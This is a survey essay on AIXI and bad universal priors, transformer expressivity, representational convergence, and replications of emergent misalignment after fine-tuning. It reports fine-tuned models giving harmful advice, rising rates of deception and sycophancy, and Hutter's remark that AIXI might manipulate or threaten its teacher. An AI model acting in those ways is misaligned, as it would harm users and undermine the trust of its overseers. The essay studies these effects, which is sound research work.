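In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used universal machines to predict sequences. His method gives each program of length l the weight 2^(−l), which is the probability of getting that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. To predict the next bit of a sequence, the method keeps the programs whose output matches the sequence so far, then adds up the weights of those that output 0 next and, separately, of those that output 1.

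Suppose that a program of K bits generates the sequence, and that we always guess the bit with more weight behind it. Whenever we guess wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong bit, and the method discards that weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and at least halves with each error. It never falls below 2^(−K), because the program that generates the sequence has that weight and is never discarded. So we make at most K errors, even if the sequence goes on forever.

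Changing the machine adds at most the length of the interpreter to K. If the sequence has a 100-bit program on one machine and the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a predictor using the other machine makes at most 1,100 errors. One machine's probabilities are at least a constant fraction of the other's, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives that constant as 2^(−l), where l is the interpreter's length. A long enough run of observations makes up for the difference.

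### From prediction to action

AIXI adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's method. In each cycle, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every history of actions, observations and rewards. An environment ν gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward given the history. AIXI considers essentially every environment whose probabilities a program can compute or approximate.

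A universal prior gives each of these environments a positive weight w(ν), and the weights add up to at most 1. The standard choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The value V_ν(π) of a policy π in environment ν is the total reward that π can expect there, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The policy's overall value is the weighted sum

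```
V(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π)
```

over all the environments, and AIXI is the policy that makes V(π) as large as possible.

Suppose that an agent can pull a left or a right lever and that only two programs are possible. In the 3-bit program, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the 5-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent considers the shorter program four times as likely. It pulls the left lever, and if the reward is 0, it discards the shorter program and pulls the right lever from then on. AIXI makes this calculation with infinitely many programs and plans all its future actions at once, which no computer can do exactly.

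In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) writes that fixing "any reasonable U" as the universal machine, along with a lifetime and the sets of possible actions and observations, uniquely determines what AIXI does. He contrasts AIXI with Bayesian statistics in general, which leaves the prior open. If the choice of U made little difference, AIXI would be one agent with many equivalent definitions, just as P is one class with many equivalent definitions. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

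### A machine on which every policy is optimal

Leike and Hutter's first construction applies to an agent that has a finite lifetime of m steps and ignores any reward after that. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. They modify an ordinary universal machine U to get a new machine U′, which reads the first m bits of each program as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, U′ replaces the agent's action with the opposite one. It then runs the rest of the program as U would, using the altered actions.

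With m = 3, there are eight masks. If the agent plans the actions 010, the mask 000 leaves them unchanged, 001 turns them into 011, and so on. Together, the eight masks produce each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Any other plan gives the same eight sequences in a different order. The masks all have the same length, so they carry the same weight, and the agent expects the same rewards whatever it does. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own mask bit and the agent can't infer the next bit from the ones it has learned.

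U′ is still universal, since a program that starts with m zeros runs exactly as it would on U. But every policy is now optimal, so what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior.

They point out that U′ is unnatural, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer, and that it must be built for a particular lifetime. The result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m steps. Prediction has a similar weakness. An interpreter of m bits allows m extra errors, so the invariance theorem guarantees nothing about the first m predictions.

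### A machine that makes AIXI follow a dogma

The other construction doesn't require the agent to have a finite lifetime. It starts with any policy π that a program can compute, such as "always pull the left lever", and any small number ε. Leike and Hutter define a punishing environment that behaves exactly like ξ, the mixture of environments AIXI ordinarily uses, as long as the agent follows π. If the agent departs from π, it receives a reward of 0 at that step and every later step.

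They then give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture ξ a weight of ε/2. The result is still a universal prior because every environment has a positive weight. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.5 and 0.05, so the punishing environment has 0.5/0.55 = 0.909 of the total and ξ has 0.091.

While the agent follows π, the two components predict the same observations and rewards, so nothing it sees can change these shares. Suppose that under ξ it expects a value v above 0.1 from continuing to follow π. Its choice looks like this:

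| | Punishing environment | Ordinary mixture ξ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 0.909 | 0.091 | |
| Follow π | v | v | v, which is above 0.1 |
| Depart from π | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.091 |

Even if departing from π would give the highest possible reward under ξ, it is worth at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091. Following π is worth more than 0.1, so AIXI follows π. The choice and the shares are the same at the next step, so it follows π again. It will consider departing only if the value of following π falls to 0.1 or below. Leike and Hutter call a prior with this effect a dogmatic prior.

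Suppose the left lever actually gives a reward of 0.2 every time and the right lever gives 0.9. An agent with the dogma "always pull the left lever" can learn that the left lever gives 0.2, and that reward is enough to keep it there. It then gets 0.7 less than it could on every pull, although a single pull of the right lever would have shown that the punishment doesn't exist. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in which AIXI gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, it does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

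A small enough ε makes AIXI imitate any computable policy π almost perfectly. For example, if each reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, the rewards after step 500 make up less than 1 percent of the total. There are only finitely many possible histories of up to 500 steps, and π has a positive expected value after each of them. If ε is below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for all 500 steps, and its score in every environment is within 1 percentage point of π's. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact, and π doesn't have to be computable.

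The choice of universal machine matters to anyone who uses AIXI to study how a powerful agent would behave. Hutter expected AIXI to improve itself, since this would help it collect more reward, and he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher among its possible behaviours. But an AIXI agent with a finite lifetime improves itself on one universal machine and never does on another. A proof that AIXI behaves in a certain way therefore has to name the machine or state a condition that rules out priors like the ones these machines give it.

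### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A policy's Legg–Hutter intelligence is its weighted value V(π), so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the test and the agent use the same universal machine. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be almost anything.

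Suppose we fix the test and change only the agent's machine. The policy that minimises expected reward gets the lowest score. No program can compute this policy exactly, but a program can come arbitrarily close by storing the policy's actions for the first several hundred steps in a table. A dogmatic prior then makes AIXI imitate that program, so AIXI scores close to the minimum.

We can also keep the agent and change the test. We define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and 1 forever if it starts with any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.9 in the test, AIXI scores at most 0.1, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.9. Similarly, there is a test on which a policy of doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as we like. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely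 subjective.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The definition doesn't involve weights, so the choice of machine can't affect whether a policy meets it. However, Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

To see why, suppose that some rival policy did at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere. The two must act differently after some history. Define an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would, and 0 forever if it doesn't. A program can specify this environment, so it belongs to the class. But π does better in it than the rival, which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds for any π, even "do nothing", so Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but it also gives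 no reason to prefer AIXI.

### Why a predictor recovers from a bad prior and AIXI may not

Under Leike and Hutter's formula, an interpreter running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs only −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for ε = 0.1. This change of machine would raise the limit on errors by just 4 for Solomonoff's method, but it can determine every action AIXI ever takes.

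Changing the machine can multiply the weight of one environment relative to another by a large constant. A predictor sees the next bit whether it guessed right or wrong, so each error reduces the weight of the programs that caused it, and the effect of the constant disappears after a limited number of errors. But an agent that pulls the left of two levers doesn't learn what reward the right one would have given. If the prior makes the right lever look dangerous, the agent avoids it and never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

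AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy. As it keeps following that policy, its estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value. But it can remain very wrong about actions it never takes.

Dogmatic priors are an extreme case, but Laurent Orseau proved that some failure of this kind happens on every universal machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other leads through a long stretch without reward. An agent like AIXI eventually stops trying the unrewarding action, because the chance of finding something better no longer justifies the lost reward. A second environment is identical until the agent has stopped, but the neglected action then becomes much better. The agent has seen the same history, so it behaves the same way, and from then on its value is 1/2 below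 the best possible. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

AIXI-like agents do learn to act optimally in some narrower classes of environments. For example, they do so in environments with finitely many states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, provided the agent plans further and further ahead as time passes. Exploring the whole environment then takes up a shrinking share of the period it plans for. If its planning horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still stop it from learning to act optimally in these environments.

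### Looking for a natural machine

An obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine with a threat of eternal punishment built in. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a universal machine is natural if it doesn't make any intuitively complex string look simple. They argue that assembly language is fairly unbiased, because a string hidden in a new programming language appears in full in the compiled program.

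Rathmanner and Hutter consider formalizing this by requiring the machine to have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But they admit that choosing the most natural reference machine would be circular, and theorists haven't agreed on one. Theorists face a similar difficulty when they define "reasonable" for the invariance thesis.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He gave each universal machine a probability of simulating each other one, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for a distribution over machines that these simulations would leave unchanged. This would have given every machine a weight without singling one out in advance. He found that no such distribution exists.

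Even with an agreed reference machine U, requiring short interpreters would not exclude every bad machine. Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds, where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on itself:

| Machine | Bits needed to run U on it | Bits needed to run it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

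For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine needs a million-bit interpreter, so a limit on interpreter length could exclude it. A dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs a 4-bit interpreter in one direction, and in the other the length depends mainly on how complicated the dogma is. The limit would therefore exclude complicated dogmas but allow very simple ones such as "do nothing".

Leike also found a problem with AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs of limited length and running time, and uses only those it can prove never overstate the value of their own policy. Leike built a universal machine that first spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, and the machine gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But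 a proof that even one program is acceptable would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, that can't be proved within arithmetic, so AIXItl never accepts a program.

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on what a machine outputs, so it is exactly the same on these two machines. AIXItl can fail on one of them because its behaviour also depends on what it can prove about the machine.

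### Adding exploration

We can change the agent so that it explores more, instead of searching for a better machine. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random in proportion to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior above, it picks the punishing environment about 91 percent of the time. The other picks come from the ordinary mixture, and for many of those environments the best policy departs from π. If the agent departs from π and receives any reward, it can rule out the punishing environment for good. The chance of picking the punishing environment 50 times in a row is less than 1 percent.

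Leike proved that for every environment in the class, the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best possible value shrinks to zero. This holds for any prior that gives every environment a positive weight, so changing the universal machine doesn't affect the result. However, Leike gives no rate at which the gap shrinks, and a bad prior can still make the agent perform poorly for a very long time.

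A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares the agent with the best policy available from its current position. If the punishment is real, Thompson sampling will probably depart from π eventually and get a reward of 0 from then on. Every policy is then equally good, so the gap is zero and the agent counts as optimal. AIXI with the dogmatic prior would have avoided the punishment. The agent can find out which of the two worlds it is in only by departing from π and risking the punishment.

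BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, adds periods of exploration to AIXI. Its average gap also shrinks to zero on any universal machine, if its planning horizon grows slowly enough. Leike and Hutter object that it has to explore even when it expects this to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They also doubt that this kind of optimality is a good goal, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap where the best policy is easy to find.

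Leike gets a stronger result for environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. If the agent's discounting of future rewards also meets certain conditions, the total reward Thompson sampling loses relative to the best policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The comparison now includes mistakes made from the first step onward. But recoverability is an assumption about the world, and a researcher who worries about irreversible actions can't rely on it.

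### AIXI since 2025

Some recent universal agents have exploration built in. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines an agent called AIQI that doesn't model its environment. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above 0, AIQI can be set up so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible. They cite a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can do this in every computable environment if ε is below 1/4. AIQI's random actions get around that theorem and also keep it from getting permanently stuck with a dogma. But an agent that never stops acting at random will eventually take any fatal action that remains available to it.

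The proof also assumes that AIQI's set of candidate predictors contains the correct one, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is a strong assumption because the rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictors. Kim and Lee can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the device. The correct predictor then needs only some positive weight. A different universal machine could change how long AIQI takes to learn, but not the guarantee about its eventual behavior.

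AIXI has a related problem with self-reference. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the AIXI framework as today's best understanding of machine superintelligence in the limit, but notes that AIXI isn't computable and considers only computable environments. It therefore can't treat itself as part of the world, or correctly model a world that contains another AIXI.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) addresses both limitations with agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. It too uses reflective oracles, so that the worlds an agent considers possible can include other agents like it. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent can treat its own choice as evidence about the copy's choice, and it cooperates where standard game theory recommends defecting.

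The embedded agents also start from a Solomonoff prior, which still requires choosing a universal machine. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the prior favours worlds with similar agents because one piece of code can describe several of them, which makes the world's program shorter. How much shorter the program is depends on the machine. On a machine biased against such worlds, an agent could initially give very little weight to the possibility that others will act as it does.

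## Testing trained networks: as machines, as representations and as behaviour

Developers specify a trained network by its architecture, its training data and an optimiser. The architecture is the arithmetic that turns inputs into outputs, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the weights so that the outputs fit the data better. This specification includes no explicit beliefs or goals, so if a network has anything like them, researchers have to infer them from its weights or behaviour. AIXI's definition, by contrast, contains a prior and a sum of rewards, so theorists can replace the prior and work out what the agent does differently.

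It is unclear what a translation between two networks should preserve. We can compare which problems they can solve, how they represent their inputs internally, or how they behave after the same training, and the evidence for agreement differs in each case.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

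To prove anything about transformers, theorists have to specify how scores become the weights in the average and how many bits the model keeps for each number (its precision). Softmax attention, which real models use, gives every position a positive weight, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Hard attention gives all the weight to the position with the highest score, or shares it equally among positions that tie.

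A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, so theorists compare it with circuits of fixed depth. AC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with polynomially many AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Both classes lie inside P. Deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros (majority) and whether its number of ones is odd (parity) are both in TC⁰ but not in AC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the results for inputs of length n:

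| Attention | Precision | Intermediate steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, one position | Any | None | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Softmax, or hard with ties shared | Constant | None | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Softmax, or hard with ties shared | About log n bits | None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Hard with ties shared | About log n bits | Polynomially many | Exactly P |

Majority shows why the details of attention and precision matter. If attention gives every position the same weight, the average is the fraction of ones, which the model can compare with 1/2. Hard attention to a single position can't take this average. A model with constant precision can't store it accurately enough. For example, 500/1,000 and 501/1,000 are the same when rounded to 8 binary places.

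*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists further choices that change the results, including how the model encodes positions, which positions it can attend to and how it normalises its vectors. Theorists therefore can't say what "a transformer" computes in a single pass without saying which kind they mean.

### Polynomially many steps give P

A language model can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with polynomially many intermediate steps solve exactly the problems in P. For the proof, they simulated Turing machines on transformers and transformers on Turing machines.

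The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions its heads moved. It doesn't record what is on the tapes, so the transformer has to reconstruct the symbol under each head from the earlier tokens.

The transformer first needs the head's position. If a head has moved right, right, left and right, it is at cell 2. Attention averages the moves, so it gives 2/4 after these four steps, and 2/7 if the head is at cell 2 again after seven. To recognise these as the same cell, the transformer forms the pairs (2/4, 1/4) and (2/7, 1/7), which point in the same direction, and rescales them to the same length, which makes them equal. Attention can then find the most recent token that wrote to this cell and copy the symbol. The small network in the layer uses the state and the symbols to look up the machine's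 next move. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus those needed to write the output.

In the other direction, a multitape Turing machine can simulate the transformer by going through all the earlier positions for each token and computing the weighted averages. For an input of length n and t intermediate tokens, this takes about n² + t² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Converting a Turing machine that takes n³ steps to a transformer and back therefore gives a bound of about n⁶ steps. This slowdown is no worse than that of going from several tapes to one, and polynomial time stays polynomial.

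Both directions assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The simulation of a Turing machine on a transformer also assumes hard attention that is shared between tied positions, positions that attend to earlier positions but not to themselves, and layers that can select part of a vector before normalising it. Standard transformers differ on all three points. The upper bound doesn't need these three assumptions, so for real architectures, the claim that transformers can solve no more than P is better supported than the claim that they can solve all of P.

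Later papers replace some of the assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that constant precision is enough to simulate a circuit with T gates in T steps, if the length of the vectors grows as log n. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with chain of thought can carry out any computation. However, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that this construction takes exponentially many steps. They know of no other construction in which a single softmax network of fixed size handles every input.

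Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the slowdown by letting the network grow. Their softmax transformers simulate t steps with a number of tokens proportional to t plus the input length, even with rounded numbers. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. However, the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the longest running time allowed, whereas a Turing machine is one finite program for inputs of every length. None of the known simulations with softmax attention therefore has both a fixed program and polynomial overhead.

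### What training finds

All these theorems concern whether suitable weights exist. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, so it may never reach the ones in the proof. Parity is the standard example. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) recounts that David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that computes parity exactly, but found that standard training fails on the same task. The paper proposes measuring what share of possible weight settings solves a task at each input length, since training is less likely to find a solution when that share is very small.

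*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories of transformers with the results of training small transformers. No theory fitted all the results. Predictions that a task would be hard were usually right, and much more reliable than predictions that a task would be easy. On parity, the networks failed even on the examples they had trained on. Altabaa and colleagues take this as a sign that the optimiser is the obstacle, so theories in which parity is impossible for transformers predict the failure for the wrong reason.

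Some predictions of difficulty were also wrong. Theories based on hard attention imply that transformers can't compute majority, but the trained networks learned it and remained accurate on inputs longer than those in training.

Two theories can agree about what transformers can express but imply different choices in training. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. Models with six layers did badly on puzzles that needed close to 16,000 tokens, although their training included puzzles of that length. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction keeps the network's size fixed and increases precision, which suggests using more bits, but switching from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction keeps precision low and increases the network's size, and adding two layers fixed the poor performance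 on long puzzles.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) used an idealised model of learning to study what a network can learn from short examples and then apply to longer ones. They showed that if the network writes its chain of thought with a fixed, finite set of tokens, every problem it can learn with guaranteed generalisation to longer inputs is in TC⁰. Transformers with no intermediate steps have the same limit, and most theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P.

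The guarantee again covers all Turing machine computations if the set of tokens can grow. Kraus and colleagues give each tape cell its own label and have the network record the old and new values for every change. They also trained transformers from scratch on parity with chain of thought. These failed on longer inputs, and adding the labels and change records improved the results.

Considered as machines, transformers have a result much like the one for Turing machines and RAMs, with a proof and a polynomial bound on the overhead of simulation. The result lets claims of the form "some network of this type can solve this problem" carry over from one type of machine to another. What a developer will get by training a network also depends on the data and the optimiser, which the simulations don't cover.

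### Whether networks represent things alike

Two networks could solve the same problems by quite different internal methods. Researchers study this by comparing representations, the vectors that a network computes for its inputs at some layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the representations of different networks are becoming more alike as the networks improve. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between two items in increasingly similar ways. The paper hypothesizes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it names after Plato's ideal forms.

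The vectors of two networks can't be compared number by number, because they may differ in length and the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth in the other. Huh and colleagues therefore compared neighbours. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the k items whose vectors were closest in each model, and calculated the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. If k is 3 and the lists are items 2, 5, 9 and items 5, 9, 14, the share is 2/3. The average share over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, which is 1 if the two lists always match and 0 if they never overlap.

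*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) re-examined the evidence, which rested on comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours (k = 10) in a collection of 1,024 items. A collection that small may contain only a few dogs, so two models can agree on the neighbours of a photograph of a terrier merely because both separate dogs from buildings. A million items include thousands of dogs, so the models have to agree about much finer differences. The paper finds that the trend towards agreement in better language models weakens as the collection grows. Ten neighbours chosen at random from a million would overlap by about 0.001 percent, so an overlap of 1 percent is far above chance, but the paper treats figures of this size as partial and coarse agreement.

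*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that the score also ignores how far away the neighbours are. If an item has the same three nearest neighbours in two models, the score is perfect even if their distances are 1, 2 and 3 in one model and 1, 50 and 900 in the other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested stricter measures on vision and language models. The models still agreed about which items are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, and this agreement generally increased with the models' capacity. Convergence weakened as the measures required the distances themselves to match more closely.

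*From Plato to Aristotle* cites a theorem by Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues about models that make their predictions through a final linear layer. According to the theorem, the representation in such a model is identifiable up to an invertible linear map. Roughly, if two of these models always make the same predictions, we can convert one model's vectors into the other's by a reversible combination of stretching, rotating and shearing.

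This is a real translation, but it doesn't preserve neighbours. Suppose a model places three items at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. Multiplying every first coordinate by 10 moves the second item to (10, 0), which makes the third the nearest. The final layer can undo the stretch by dividing that coordinate by 10, so the predictions stay the same. The theorem also assumes identical predictions, while separately trained networks normally differ in some of theirs. It therefore can't explain the measured agreement between neighbours.

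Any statement of the hypothesis has to specify which transforms count as preserving a representation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform", and notes that researchers restrict the transforms in different ways, for example to shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Without a restriction, the claim is almost empty, because some reversible transform connects any two models that each give different inputs different vectors. The restriction plays the same role as the limit to polynomial overhead in the invariance thesis, but researchers haven't settled on one. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), they also haven't agreed on what the representations converge to.

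Model stitching is a more practical test. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes it as a rigorous way to test whether two networks' representations are interchangeable. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the combination still works. This is closer to simulation than counting neighbours is, because it measures the loss in performance. But the result applies only to the networks and inputs tested, and it gives no bound on the loss for another pair of networks.

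Even if networks represented pictures and sentences in very similar ways, they could still behave differently. For example, two models can represent the same request similarly, and one can refuse it while the other complies.

### Emergent misalignment in different models

Many claims in alignment research are about behaviour, and researchers can check directly whether they hold in other models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of data. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

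The size of the effect depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on eight questions Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using 5,400 examples. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The effect is how many points lower the insecure copy scored than the secure one, so it excludes any damage that fine-tuning on code does in general. They ran the open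 models with two random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices in training.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
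| Seven others | 4 to 120 | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

GPT-4o showed the effect again, at 2.38 points. Only two of the 12 open models showed it with both seeds. In three others, the result depended on the seed, so the finding doesn't always carry over even between two training runs of the same model.

The training data mattered more than the choice of model. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned on the same benchmark, partly because its questions about harm and safety are close to the subject of the training. In five of the seven cases where insecure code had an effect, stopping training early avoided the effect, and by then the model had already learned at least 90 percent of the coding task.

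Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used one procedure for eight open models and 13 sets of training data. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with 3,202 test items, and left out items on the same subject as the training data. Their measure is the increase in a behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 20 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 percent afterwards, it has risen by 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives 0.5. These are the averages over all the training sets:

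| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The effect of the same procedure thus ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the largest possible effect. Some of this spread may come from the method. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and parts of it were left untouched by the fine-tuning method, which trains a small set of added weights. Domingues and colleagues also used only one seed for each combination,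 which is a serious limitation because the seed made a large difference in Schreiber and Goldstein's results.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 for insecure code, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The range of sizes tested may explain the difference, because the correlation for code came mainly from models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the other study has 70 billion. The absence of larger models could also explain why insecure code, the original training data, produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions when Domingues and colleagues averaged across their models.

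That zero doesn't mean the insecure code had no effect, because the same fine-tuned models scored 0.18 for discrimination. A single rate also hides differences between models that seem equally misaligned. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the scores for at least one behaviour, most often deception, differed by more than 0.20. They hope their benchmark will become a shared standard. Like the word RAM, it would then be a convention that makes results easier to compare.

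Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects. This is the weakest of the claims researchers have made about emergent misalignment, and it carries over best, holding in several model families, though not in every model. The stronger claim that insecure code makes language models broadly misaligned fails for most of the open models, and a rate such as 20 percent applies only to one model, one training run and one set of questions. A simulation theorem limits the slowdown even on machines that nobody has tried yet, but the evidence for these claims is all measurement, which puts no limit on how much the results could differ in the next model.

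Researchers might be able to predict the result for a new model without a theorem. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and found that they could use it to predict how well aligned the answer to each question would be afterwards. If such a predictor also worked on model families it had not been fitted to, researchers could estimate how much of a finding would carry over before repeating the experiment.

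## Attempts to relate agent models to one another

Turing machines and RAMs both take a string and return an answer, so theorists know what a simulation of one by the other has to preserve. AIXI, logical inductors and trained networks share no such task.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7", and revises them as a program lists more proven theorems. The probabilities serve as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a sentence pays 1 if it is true. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. They required that no polynomial-time trading strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

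| | AIXI | Logical inductor | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Observations and rewards | A growing list of theorems | Data such as text or images |
| Beliefs | Weights on computable environments | Probabilities of mathematical sentences | None specified |
| Actions | One in each cycle | None | Outputs, which other software may carry out |
| Goals | As much reward as possible | None | None specified, though training rewards some outputs |
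| Computing limits | None, so no computer can run it | Computable but extremely slow | A fixed amount of arithmetic per output |
| Part of the world it models? | No | Only in that it has beliefs about its own probabilities | Not specified |

A translation between AIXI and a logical inductor could preserve only beliefs, because a logical inductor has no actions or goals. Even their beliefs are about different things. AIXI assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, but it doesn't need them for the results of calculations because it has unlimited computing power. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to those results. A trained network's specification doesn't include any beliefs or goals that a translation could start from.

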